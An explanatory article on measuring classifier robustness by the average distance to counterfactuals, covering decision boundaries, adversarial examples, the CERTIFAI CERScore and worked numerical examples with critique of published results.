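# Average distance to counterfactuals as a measure of classifier robustness

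## What are a decision boundary, a counterfactual and an adversarial example?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs change their answer when someone alters the input very slightly. The average distance to counterfactuals is one way to measure that weakness. For each input in a set, one finds the nearest point that the classifier puts in a different class, and then one averages the distances. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) proposed a score of this kind for auditors who can see only a classifier's predictions. A large average suggests that the classifier is hard to fool, but the strength of that evidence depends on how "nearest" is defined and whether anyone can find the nearest point.

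### Class regions and their boundaries

Most classifiers in this literature compute a score f_k(x) for each class k on input x, then predict the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these raw scores are called logits.

An input is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. A loan application that records only income and age is a point in the plane, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction changes, where the two highest class scores are equal. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the boundary using the logit margin, which is the score of a class minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is positive inside the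 region of that class and zero on its boundary. It is a difference between scores, so it is not the same as the distance to the boundary, which is a length in the input space.

Measuring that length requires a norm, a rule for the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. For example, brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, is a change with ℓ∞ length 0.01, ℓ2 length 0.28 and ℓ1 length 7.84. Brightening a single pixel by 0.28 has the same ℓ2 length, but its ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lengths are also 0.28. An ℓ∞ limit therefore permits many tiny changes at once, while an ℓ2 limit caps their combined size. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that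 neither norm perfectly models what people perceive as a small change.

### Two literatures, one kind of point

The term "counterfactual" entered this subject through work on explaining automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) asked what an institution could usefully tell a person whom its automated system had turned down. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Such a statement gives another input with a different outcome, without describing the model's internals. Ideally that input differs as little as possible from the real one. They borrow this idea from the philosophical notion of the closest possible world. They make no causal claim. The statement describes how the model responds to its inputs, so it can be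 true even if nobody knows how income, age and career affect one another.

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is its distance from the original input. The second is the squared gap between the model's output and the desired output, multiplied by a weight that they raise until the gap is small enough.

Their experiments also show how much the nearest counterfactual depends on the choice of distance. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39. Under plain squared Euclidean distance, the nearest counterfactual cut the grade-point average to 1.5 and lowered the exam score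 only to 38.4. Grade points span a much narrower range than exam points, so even a relatively large change in grades adds little to the distance. For another student, the method produced a grade-point average of −1.6. When they kept the same network but switched to an ℓ1 distance that divides each change by the typical spread of that feature, the first student's grades stayed at 3.1 and the exam score moved to 34.

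Adversarial examples come instead from the study of image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term for images that they had changed imperceptibly so that a network misclassified them. They chose a target label, then looked for the change with the smallest ℓ2 length that made the network output that label, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it, again by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the target. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a close and visually similar image that the network misclassified. In one set of pictures, the photo-recognition network AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich. The average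 distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

Linear classifiers have this problem as well as deep networks. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a simple linear classifier to zero with an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), readers had often mistaken the result for a flaw of deep networks in particular.

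An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. A counterfactual is a nearby point that the classifier assigns to a different class, whether or not that class is correct.

Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted search, which had to reach a named class. An untargeted search may end in any class other than the original one. Sharma and colleagues allow for both. Their basic search requires only that the prediction differ, and a user can add the requirement that it be a particular class. The nearest point in any other class is never further away than the nearest point in one chosen class. With only two classes, as when a bank either grants or refuses a loan, the two kinds of search are equivalent.

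### The minimal distance

Behind both kinds of search lies a single quantity. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define it for an input x as

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖₂ such that the prediction at x + r differs from the prediction at x.

They call it the robustness of the classifier at x. Zhao calls it the local robust radius, and Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call it the input margin. These are names for the same thing, apart from the choice of norm. One can also picture Δ(x) as the radius of the largest ball around x inside which the prediction never changes. (Strictly it is a limit, since the scores tie on the boundary itself and the prediction may flip only just beyond it. Nothing practical turns on this.)

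The definition does not use the true label of x. If the classifier already mislabels x, an attacker who wants a wrong answer does not need to change anything, but Δ(x) may still be large.

### The linear case, and an example in the plane

For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. Each class k has a vector of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and its score is f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k. Suppose the classifier puts x in class i, and let g = f_i(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of class i over a rival j. Moving the input by r changes this lead by (w_i − w_j) · r. The input reaches the boundary between the two classes when the lead has fallen to zero, which requires

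(w_i − w_j) · r = −g.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖₂ ‖r‖₂ in size. So any r that closes the lead has length at least g / ‖w_i − w_j‖₂, and a step at right angles to the boundary has exactly that length. The distance from x to the boundary between i and j is therefore

d_ij(x) = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖₂.

The numerator is the score gap, and the denominator is the rate at which the gap closes per unit of movement in the most efficient direction. As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, when there are several rivals, the region of class i is a polyhedron, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. Δ(x) is therefore the smallest of the distances d_ij(x) over all rivals j. For other norms, only the denominator changes. Measuring the move in the ℓ∞ norm means measuring the weight difference in the ℓ1 norm, and vice versa.

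Take three classes in the plane, with scores

- f_A = 0
- f_B = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10
- f_C = −6x₁ + 8x₂ − 12

At the origin the scores are 0, −10 and −12, so the classifier predicts A, and B is the runner-up.

| Rival | Lead of A at the origin | Length of weight difference (ℓ2) | Distance to boundary (ℓ2) | Nearest boundary point (ℓ2) | Distance to boundary (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 5 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |
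| C | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | (−0.72, 0.96) | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 |

Class C is nearer than B, even though B has the higher score. The predicted class's lead over C is slightly larger than its lead over B, but as the input moves, the lead over C shrinks twice as fast. So Δ at the origin is 1.2, and an untargeted search that finds the optimum ends in C. A search that targets B must travel a distance of 2. Assuming that the runner-up by score is also the nearest class would overstate the minimal distance by two thirds.

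The gap between two scores does not measure the distance to a decision boundary. Multiplying all three scores by ten makes every gap ten times larger but doesn't change the predictions, the boundaries or the distances.

Still, score gaps take much less computation than distances, so Ngnawé and colleagues examined when a score gap can stand in for a distance. The last layer of a typical network is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. In the space of those features, the gap between the top two scores is proportional to the distance from the boundary if the weight differences between all pairs of classes have equal length. (In the example above they have lengths 5 and 10.) This doesn't establish how score gaps relate to distances in the space of inputs, so they tested networks that had been adversarially trained, that is, trained on inputs perturbed to fool the classifier.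 Across small colour photographs from two standard datasets, the rank correlation between an image's score gap and its estimated distance to the boundary reached 0.86. The correlation was strong for most of the networks but clearly weaker for two. The score gap is therefore a fair guide to which inputs lie close to the boundary in many adversarially trained networks, but one has to check this for each network.

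### Why the formula is only local for a neural network

Many neural networks are linear within patches of the input space, though not across all of it. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, describe this geometry for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a great many flat-sided tiles. Within each tile, every score is exactly a linear function plus a constant, and the slopes differ from tile to tile. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, behave approximately this way.

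The linear formula uses the slopes at x, so it is exact if the ball around x that just reaches the boundary fits inside the tile containing x. Otherwise, it can overestimate or underestimate the distance. For example, an input with a single feature might have a lead of 10 at x = 0. If the lead falls by 1 per unit up to x = 1 and by 9 per unit after that, the formula gives a distance of 10, but the lead reaches zero at x = 2. If the lead instead falls by 9 per unit up to x = 1 and by 0.1 per unit after that, the formula gives about 1.1, but the boundary in that direction is at x = 11.

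Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues handle this by recomputing the linear approximation after every step, but they have no guarantee that the point they reach is the nearest. Ngnawé and colleagues describe the exact distance as intractable for deep networks in general. A search can still give an upper limit, because Δ(x) is no larger than the distance to any differently classified point the search finds.

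### White-box and black-box access

How tight an upper limit one can find depends partly on how much of the classifier one can see. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks as those by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. It calls this a very strong assumption, made mainly to test systems against a worst-case adversary. White-box access helps in measuring distance mainly because it provides the gradient, the list of rates at which a score changes as each input feature changes. In a linear classifier, the gradient of a score is its weight vector. In a network, the gradients at x replace the weights in the distance formula and indicate a promising direction to search.

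Someone with black-box access to a classifier can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Sharma and colleagues use the term to mean access to predictions alone. Security researchers use it more broadly, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes systems that return scores or probabilities from those that return only the predicted label.

Scores reveal much more than labels, even in the three-class example. Someone who receives scores can query the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores of C at these points are −12, −18 and −4, so its weights are −6 and 8. The same three queries give the weights of B, which makes it possible to calculate both distances exactly. Someone who receives only labels gets "A" for all three queries and for any other query within 1.2 of the origin, so none of these queries shows which direction the boundary is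 in.

Attacking a real network takes many more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two kinds of attack that use scores. One estimates the gradient from the outputs at slightly shifted inputs, and the other tries random steps and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. Attacks that use only labels often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). An attacker can avoid many of these queries by building a substitute network and running a white-box attack on it, because the resulting adversarial examples often work on the real target too.

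Δ(x) does not depend on how much access someone has to the classifier. At the origin it is 1.2, but someone who sees only the classifier's labels may stop searching at a point in class B that is 2 away and report that distance instead.

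## How is the average distance to counterfactuals turned into a score?

The minimal distance Δ(x) describes a classifier at one input. Comparing two classifiers, or setting a standard that a classifier must meet, requires a single number for the whole classifier, and the natural choice is the mean of Δ(x) over many inputs. Researchers have calculated this mean in several ways, and the seemingly minor differences between them can change which of two classifiers scores higher.

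### Four definitions

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use the plain mean. For a classifier f with two classes, they define

ρ(f) = E[Δ(x)],

where E stands for the average over inputs drawn from the distribution of the data, and Δ(x) is an ℓ2 length. In practice one averages over a sample, such as a test set. The score depends on the classifier and on the data, but not on the true labels.

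This average differs from the margin of a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier whose training pushes the boundary away from the closest training points. As Fawzi and colleagues point out, the margin is traditionally the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary. A single point very close to the boundary therefore makes the margin tiny but barely changes an average over thousands of points.

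Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the length of the input before averaging:

ρ(f) = E[Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂].

The result is a proportion. The reported figure for GoogLeNet, a network that recognises photographs, is 0.0019, so the changes that fooled it were on average about 0.2% of the length of the image. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, it is 0.2, or 20%.

Sharma and colleagues define the CERScore as

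CERScore = E[d(x, c*)],

where d is any distance the user chooses and c* is the counterfactual that their search returns. The search is a genetic algorithm that may miss the nearest counterfactual, so a CERScore either equals the average distance or overstates it.

They also offer a normalised form, the NCERScore, for comparing classifiers trained on different data sets:

NCERScore = E[d(x, c*)] / Σₖ P(class k) · E[d(xᵢ, xⱼ), with xᵢ and xⱼ both in class k].

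The denominator is the expected distance between two points of the same class, with each class weighted by its share of the data. A score of 0.5 means that the average distance to a counterfactual is half that expected distance. The score can exceed 1.

Computing an average distance to counterfactuals requires choosing how to measure distance, which class the counterfactual must reach, which inputs to include and what to divide by. The table shows each group's choices, with two rows for Sharma and colleagues because they ran two sets of tests.

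| Score | Distance | Target class | Inputs averaged | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | ℓ2 | The other of two classes | All data, whatever the true label | Nothing |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | ℓ2 | Any other class | Test or validation set | Length of each input |
| CERScore, photographs | 1/SSIM, based on an index of visual similarity | Second most likely class | 50 images from each of 100 classes | Nothing |
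| NCERScore, small tables | Absolute differences, scaled by feature | Any other class (the default) | Points of the data set | Expected distance within a class |

### Which class, and which inputs?

The three-class example in the plane shows how much the distance to a counterfactual can depend on the target class. Its scores were f_A = 0, f_B = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and f_C = −6x₁ + 8x₂ − 12, and the origin was in class A, 1.2 from class C and 2 from class B. We now add two more inputs.

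At (4, 2) the scores of A, B and C are 0, 10 and −20, so the prediction is B. B's lead over A is 10 and shrinks by 5 per unit of movement, so A is 2 away. B's lead over C is 30, and their weights differ by (9, −4), a vector of length 9.85, so C is 3.05 away.

At (−2, 2), the scores for classes A, B and C are 0, −8 and 16, so the classifier predicts C. Class A is 16/10 = 1.6 away, and class B is 24/9.85 = 2.44 away.

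| Input | Prediction | Nearest other class | Distance | Second most likely class | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | C | 1.2 | B | 2 |
| (4, 2) | B | A | 2 | A | 2 |
| (−2, 2) | C | A | 1.6 | A | 1.6 |
| Average | | | 1.6 | | 1.87 |

Requiring every counterfactual to reach the second most likely class raises the average distance from 1.6 to 1.87. The whole increase comes from the origin, where the second most likely class is not the nearest one.

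With real networks, the choice of target can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of three networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box search for small changes, and aimed it at three different targets for each of 100 images. These are the average ℓ2 distances:

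| Network | To the second most likely class | To a random class | To the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.628 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 |
| MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.603 | 0.837 |

Inception-v3 has the largest average in the first column and the smallest in the other two. MobileNet goes from last place to first. An auditor who worries about any error should look at the distance to the nearest class, using the second most likely class as a convenient approximation. Distances to a particular answer are more relevant if the auditor worries that someone will force that answer.

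The choice of inputs matters mainly because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose the true class of (4, 2) is A, so the prediction of B is wrong. Fawzi and colleagues would still count its distance of 2, and the average would stay at 1.6. Weng and colleagues skip images that the network gets wrong, which would make the average (1.2 + 1.6)/2 = 1.4. According to Fawzi and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues instead used the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. The distance for (4, 2) would then be zero, and the average would fall to 0.93.

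When two classifiers differ in accuracy, skipping errors means that each classifier's distances are averaged over a different set of inputs, and the less accurate one may leave out the difficult inputs. To avoid this, one can average over only the inputs that both classify correctly, or count each error as a distance of zero.

### Which distance?

Different columns in a table have different units, and the units alone can determine which model looks more robust. For example, one loan model might use only income, and an applicant is €5,000 below its threshold. Another might use only years in the current job, and the same applicant is 5 years short.

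In raw units the distances are 5,000 (euros) and 5 (years), so the income model seems a thousand times harder to flip. If the bank records income in thousands of euros, both distances are 5. Dividing each distance by the typical spread of its feature, say €10,000 for income and 5 years for tenure, gives 0.5 and 1.0, so the tenure model now seems harder to flip. I trust this last comparison most because it relates each change to how much applicants differ.

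*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022), a later framework that also scores models by their distance to counterfactuals, lets the user divide by any of three measures of a feature's spread: its range, its standard deviation or its mean absolute deviation. Suppose the incomes in the loan data span €40,000, while a few long-serving employees stretch the range of tenure to 45 years. Dividing by the range gives 5,000/40,000 = 0.125 for the income model and 5/45 = 0.111 for the tenure model, which puts the income model ahead again.

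For tables, Sharma and colleagues add up absolute differences in the numerical features and mismatches in the categorical ones, such as occupation. If they have the training data, they can divide each numerical difference by the feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their own median), as Wachter and colleagues did. Someone without the training data can't compute this deviation, which is a problem for a score meant for outside auditors. An auditor could estimate it from the inputs used in the audit, but two auditors with different samples would then scale the same difference by different amounts.

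Sharma and colleagues changed their formula for combining numerical and categorical features between the two versions of their paper. In the 2019 preprint, they weight each part by the share of features that are of that type. In the 2020 conference paper, they add the two parts without weights.

The choice of formula can change which counterfactual is nearest. Suppose a table has three numerical features and one categorical feature. One candidate counterfactual changes the numerical features by a scaled total of 0.5, and another changes only the category. Under the preprint's formula, their distances are 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the category change is nearer. Under the conference formula, the distances are 0.5 and 1, so the numerical change is nearer. When every feature is numerical, the two formulas give the same distances.

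For images, Sharma and colleagues use SSIM, the structural similarity index, which they describe as closer than Euclidean distance to human judgements of whether two images look alike. They treat it as running from 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones. To turn similarity into distance, they take the reciprocal:

d(x, c) = 1 / SSIM(x, c).

This distance is 1 for two identical images, whereas any ordinary distance would be 0. It also grows without limit as the similarity approaches zero. An SSIM of 0.5 gives a distance of 2, and an SSIM of 0.01 gives 100. A few counterfactuals that look nothing like their originals can therefore dominate the average.

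### What to divide by

Dividing each distance by the length of the input, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do, makes the score independent of the overall scale. If every pixel value in a data set is multiplied by 255, the distances and the lengths grow by the same factor. But the length of an input also depends on where zero lies. In the running example, (4, 2) has length 4.47 and (−2, 2) has length 2.83, so their relative distances are 0.45 and 0.57. (4, 2) therefore has the smaller relative distance, even though it is further from the boundary in absolute terms. The origin has length zero, so it gets no score.

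Dividing the distance by the input's length is tolerable for photographs, where zero means black and the same absolute change therefore counts for more in a dark picture than in a bright one. It makes little sense for tables, because a bank can store applicants' years of birth instead of their ages without changing the distance between any two applicants, yet the length of every input changes greatly.

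Fawzi and colleagues suggest another standard of comparison, the distance between the classes. They scaled photographs of aeroplanes and cars to length one, so dividing by length would change nothing. The two classes were 0.39 apart, while the average distances to the boundary for five classifiers ranged from 0.03 to 0.06. On a task with handwritten digits, the classes were 0.72 apart. A linear SVM had an average distance of 0.08 on that task, and an SVM with a much more flexible boundary reached 0.32. The raw averages alone would not show that 0.32 is substantial and 0.04 is very small relative to the distance between classes.

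The NCERScore instead divides by the spread within classes, so it partly measures the data. Suppose a classifier with one feature predicts "high" above 5 and "low" below it. In one data set, the low points are 0 and 2, and the high points are 8 and 10. Their distances to the boundary are 5, 3, 3 and 5, with a mean of 4. The two points in each class are 2 apart, so the normalised score is 4/2 = 2. The same classifier scores lower on a data set where the low points are 0 and 4, and the high points are 6 and 10. The mean distance is then 3 and the two points in each class are 4 apart, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

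If "class" means the true class, the denominator is the same for every classifier on a single data set, so it does not affect their ranking. It also does not correct for a bad choice of units. In the loan example, it would divide 5,000 and 5 by the same number, and the income model's score would still be a thousand times as high. Sharma and colleagues do not specify whether they mean the true or the predicted class. If they mean the predicted class, each classifier has its own denominator.

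### CERTIFAI's test on photographs

Sharma and colleagues checked the CERScore against Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score. CLEVER estimates a distance within which no counterfactual exists, and needs the network's gradients to do so. If a score computed from predictions alone ranked networks the same way, auditors would not need access to a network's internals.

They took the three ImageNet networks that Weng and colleagues had used and drew 50 random images from each of 100 random classes. For each of the 5,000 images, they searched for a counterfactual in the second most likely class and averaged 1/SSIM.

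| Network | CERScore | 95% confidence interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

The CERScore and CLEVER both rank Inception-v3 first and ResNet-50 last, and Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that the CERScore can evaluate robustness without access to a model's weights. The evidence is weak because three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so a score unrelated to robustness would match CLEVER's order one time in six.

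The order of the lower two is also uncertain. Their confidence intervals overlap between 1.06 and 1.08. If the two samples are independent, the difference of 0.02 is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of 1.96, but this estimate is rough because of rounding to two decimals. An image-by-image comparison would be more precise, provided all three networks were given the same photographs. ResNet-50 ranks above MobileNet on the Carlini–Wagner distances to the second most likely class in the earlier table, so the agreement on last place depends on using CLEVER as the benchmark.

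The raw scores understate Inception-v3's lead. Identical images have a distance of 1, so only the amount above 1 is informative. That amount is 0.17 for Inception-v3, 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.08 for the third model. Inception-v3's raw score is about 10% higher than ResNet-50's, but its amount above 1 is nearly three times as large.

That excess may come from very few images. With 5,000 images, a confidence interval of ±0.08 implies that the individual distances have a standard deviation of about 2.9, assuming the usual formula. No distance can be below 1 and the mean is only 1.17, so a spread that wide requires some extreme values. A single image with an SSIM of 0.005 would have a distance of 200, enough to produce a standard deviation of about 2.8 and add 0.04 to the mean. Sharma and colleagues assume that the distances follow a normal distribution, but a normal distribution with this mean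 and spread would put almost half the images below 1, the minimum possible distance. The median distance would have been a useful check.

They also interpret the score of 1.17 as an average SSIM of 1/1.17 = 0.85. Because each distance is 1/SSIM, this figure is the harmonic mean of the SSIMs, which gives more weight to low values than the ordinary average does. For two counterfactuals with SSIMs of 1 and 0.5, the distances are 1 and 2, so the CERScore is 1.5. Its reciprocal is 0.67, but the average SSIM is 0.75. The average SSIM for Inception-v3 is therefore at least 0.85, and its counterfactuals probably look more like the originals than that figure suggests.

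### CERTIFAI's test on small tables

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues compared a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to single features, with an SVM with a curved boundary and a small neural network. They used three small data sets: diabetes risk among Pima Indians, breast cancer cases and measurements of iris flowers. Each cell gives the NCERScore, followed by the accuracy on test data.

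| Data set | Rows | Decision tree | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.486 (98.61%) |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.081 (95.80%) | 0.121 (96.50%) | 0.124 (96.50%) |
| Iris | 150 | 0.132 (95.67%) | 0.235 (95.67%) | 0.241 (95.67%) |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the neural network is the most robust on all three datasets. The table supports the narrower claim that the decision tree scores lowest. The neural network leads the SVM by only 0.003 on breast cancer and 0.006 on iris, and the scores have no confidence intervals. Retraining the network from a different random start could plausibly change its score by more than that.

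*ComplAI* gives the opposite order on iris, with robustness scores, converted to percentages, of 84.41 for an SVM and 76.12 for a neural network. De and colleagues trained their own models and used a different search and distance, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any single choice. Their lowest score, 68.65, belongs to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Tree-based models therefore come last on this data set in both studies.

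Sharma and colleagues suggest that the decision tree scores low on the diabetes data because it separates the classes poorly, which leaves more points near its boundary. That may be part of the reason, but on the iris data the tree scores far lower than the other two classifiers even though all three have the same accuracy. A plot in the preprint, which is not in the conference paper, shows the iris points lying closer to the tree's boundary. However, it shows only two of the four features, and distances in two features may not match distances in all four.

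The neural network clearly leads the SVM only in the diabetes row, and its 98.61% accuracy there looks suspicious. That is 17 percentage points above the SVM's accuracy on the same 768 patients. A gap that large on such a small data set often means that some test patients were also in the training data, or that the developers tuned the network on the test set.

The preprint also describes another network for the same data, with a higher test accuracy of 99.6% after an 80–20 split into training and test data. A fifth of the 768 patients is 153 or 154. One error among them gives 99.35%, and no errors gives 100%, so 99.6% is impossible on a single test set of that size. The figure might be an average over several splits, or it might include training data, since 765 correct out of all 768 is 99.6%. The conference version omits this figure but keeps the 98.61% and every other number in the two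 tables of robustness results. I would not rely much on the diabetes row until someone reproduces the accuracy.

### From a distance to a trust score

CognitiveScale later turned the method into a commercial product, Cortex Certifai. *Certifai* (Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) describes a toolkit that accepts only tabular data, although the original algorithm also handled images. The toolkit combines robustness, accuracy, fairness and explainability in a weighted average, with weights that the user can set.

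CognitiveScale's product documentation, *Robustness*, describes the robustness component as a normalised average of distances but does not give the formula. It suggests that compliance officers might approve models whose robustness meets a certain threshold. The threshold means the same thing for two models only if both use the same distance, target, inputs and normaliser. Otherwise a developer could meet it by rescaling a column.

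Combining robustness with other scores creates a further problem, because a good score elsewhere can hide a very short distance to counterfactuals. *ComplAI* also averages its component scores into one trust score. In a test on medical insurance data, it gave a logistic regression model a trust score of 74.45 out of 100, even though the model's robustness score was 3.20.

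## Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

The CERScore averages distances to counterfactuals, but it is meant to indicate how easily someone could fool a classifier. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by saying that a counterfactual is a nearby point with a changed prediction "and is therefore an adversarial example". That inference fails whenever the changed prediction is correct. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, which probably differs a great deal between images and tabular data.

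### One search, two kinds of result

People who want to explain a classifier and people who want to attack it can solve the same problem:

minimise d(x, c) over all points c, subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).

Here f(x) is the predicted class of x, and Δ(x) is the minimum. The search does not use the true class, so it treats correct and incorrect new predictions the same way.

A loan example adapted from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) shows both outcomes. Suppose a bank's model adds one point for each €5,000 of salary and half a point for each pet, and an applicant is one point short of approval. Suppose also that only salary affects whether applicants repay, and that earning €5,000 more would make this applicant a good risk. A change of €5,000 or of one pet counts as one unit of distance.

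The nearest counterfactual is then the salary rise, at a distance of 1. The model would be right to approve someone with that salary, so this point is not an adversarial example. The model would also approve someone with two extra pets, at a distance of 2, but that would be a mistake. The nearest mistake combines one extra pet with €2,500 more salary, at a distance of 1.5.

(An applicant who lies about her salary deceives the bank, but the classifier makes no error about the data it receives. The bank needs to check payslips, not retrain the model.)

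Classifiers usually mislabel the nearest counterfactual to an image. Sharma and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, with 99.46% accuracy on test images, and searched for counterfactuals by evolving a population of 30,000 candidate images over 1,000 generations. They show ten counterfactuals that look nearly identical to the original images, which the network had read correctly. If a picture of a 3 still looks like a 3 after the change, its true class is still 3, so the network's new answer is wrong and the counterfactual is also an adversarial example.

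### Where the true class comes in

Freiesleben argues that the two terms cannot mean the same thing, because a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For example, a counterfactual for a picture of a 3 could be the nearest picture that the classifier labels 9. That picture would really show a 9, so the classifier would not have made a mistake.

Freiesleben's formal definitions also set different requirements for distance. A counterfactual must be the nearest point with a changed prediction, while an adversarial example can be any point within a distance ε whose changed prediction is wrong. An attacker may prefer a misclassified point well past the decision boundary, because it is more likely to fool other models. A point is less useful as an explanation if it isn't the nearest one. Suppose two changed applications both succeed and differ only in that one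 also changes the applicant's gender. An applicant who sees only that one may wrongly conclude that gender affects the prediction. Freiesleben considers this difference in distance less important than the requirement that an adversarial example be misclassified.

His definitions imply a useful inequality. Every adversarial example changes the prediction, so none can be closer to x than the nearest counterfactual. If Δ_adv(x) is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, then

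Δ(x) ≤ Δ_adv(x).

In the loan example, Δ is 1 and Δ_adv is 1.5. The exact average distance to counterfactuals therefore never overstates the average distance to adversarial examples, although a CERScore from an imperfect search can. (These definitions also leave out inputs whose true class changes while the prediction stays the same.)

Freiesleben goes further and claims that using counterfactuals to measure robustness "will not work for tabular data scenarios". He argues that realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and that training images from different classes lie far apart. A search for the nearest image with a different prediction will therefore probably end at an image unlike the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. Tables have fewer features with simpler relationships, so he expects models to extrapolate better on them and more of their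 counterfactuals to be correct.

This is plausible, but he does not measure how often counterfactuals in tabular data are correct. His conclusion also seems too strong. The inequality holds for tabular data too, so a large exact distance still rules out nearby adversarial examples, although a small one is ambiguous because the applicant may be a borderline case. The decision trees' low scores in CERTIFAI's tests would be stronger evidence of weakness if someone had shown that the predictions just across the boundary were wrong.

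### Why changed pixels rarely explain anything

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that searching for a counterfactual and searching for an adversarial example are formally equivalent. They ask why the first result reads as an explanation and the second as a baffling failure. Wachter and colleagues had offered two reasons: researchers who study attacks use distances that spread tiny changes over many features, and the resulting images do not come from the space of real images, so they do not describe possible worlds.

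Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. They cite work by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel often made a network misclassify a picture. That change is concentrated and visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial examples can also occur in possible worlds, since people have printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and the photographs still fooled classifiers.

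Their own answer is that the features must mean something to the person who receives the explanation, as income does to a loan applicant. The redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. They imagine explaining an image classifier through its internal units. In their example, the network labelled a picture "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps had a value of 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the value had been 0.87. This would require units with clear meanings, which seem to be the exception.

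Meaningful features help people understand a counterfactual, but they do not make the new prediction correct. For example, a pet is a meaningful feature, but a prediction that approves a loan because the applicant has one is wrong. Freiesleben also points out that researchers have built adversarial examples for tabular data by changing features that experts consider irrelevant, while others have found meaningful counterfactuals for images without using higher-level concepts.

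Adversarially trained networks are further evidence that changing pixels directly can be enough to produce a counterfactual. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) changed the pixels of images to raise a network's confidence in a chosen class. With an ordinary network, confidence rose almost immediately but the only visible change was fine noise, whereas with adversarially trained networks, features of the chosen class appeared.

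The same networks differed greatly in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The last row shows the method Augustin and colleagues propose, which also trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated images, even perturbed ones.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2 budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% |
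| Adversarial | 90.8% | 70.4% |
| Adversarial, with unrelated images added | 93.5% | 70.5% |

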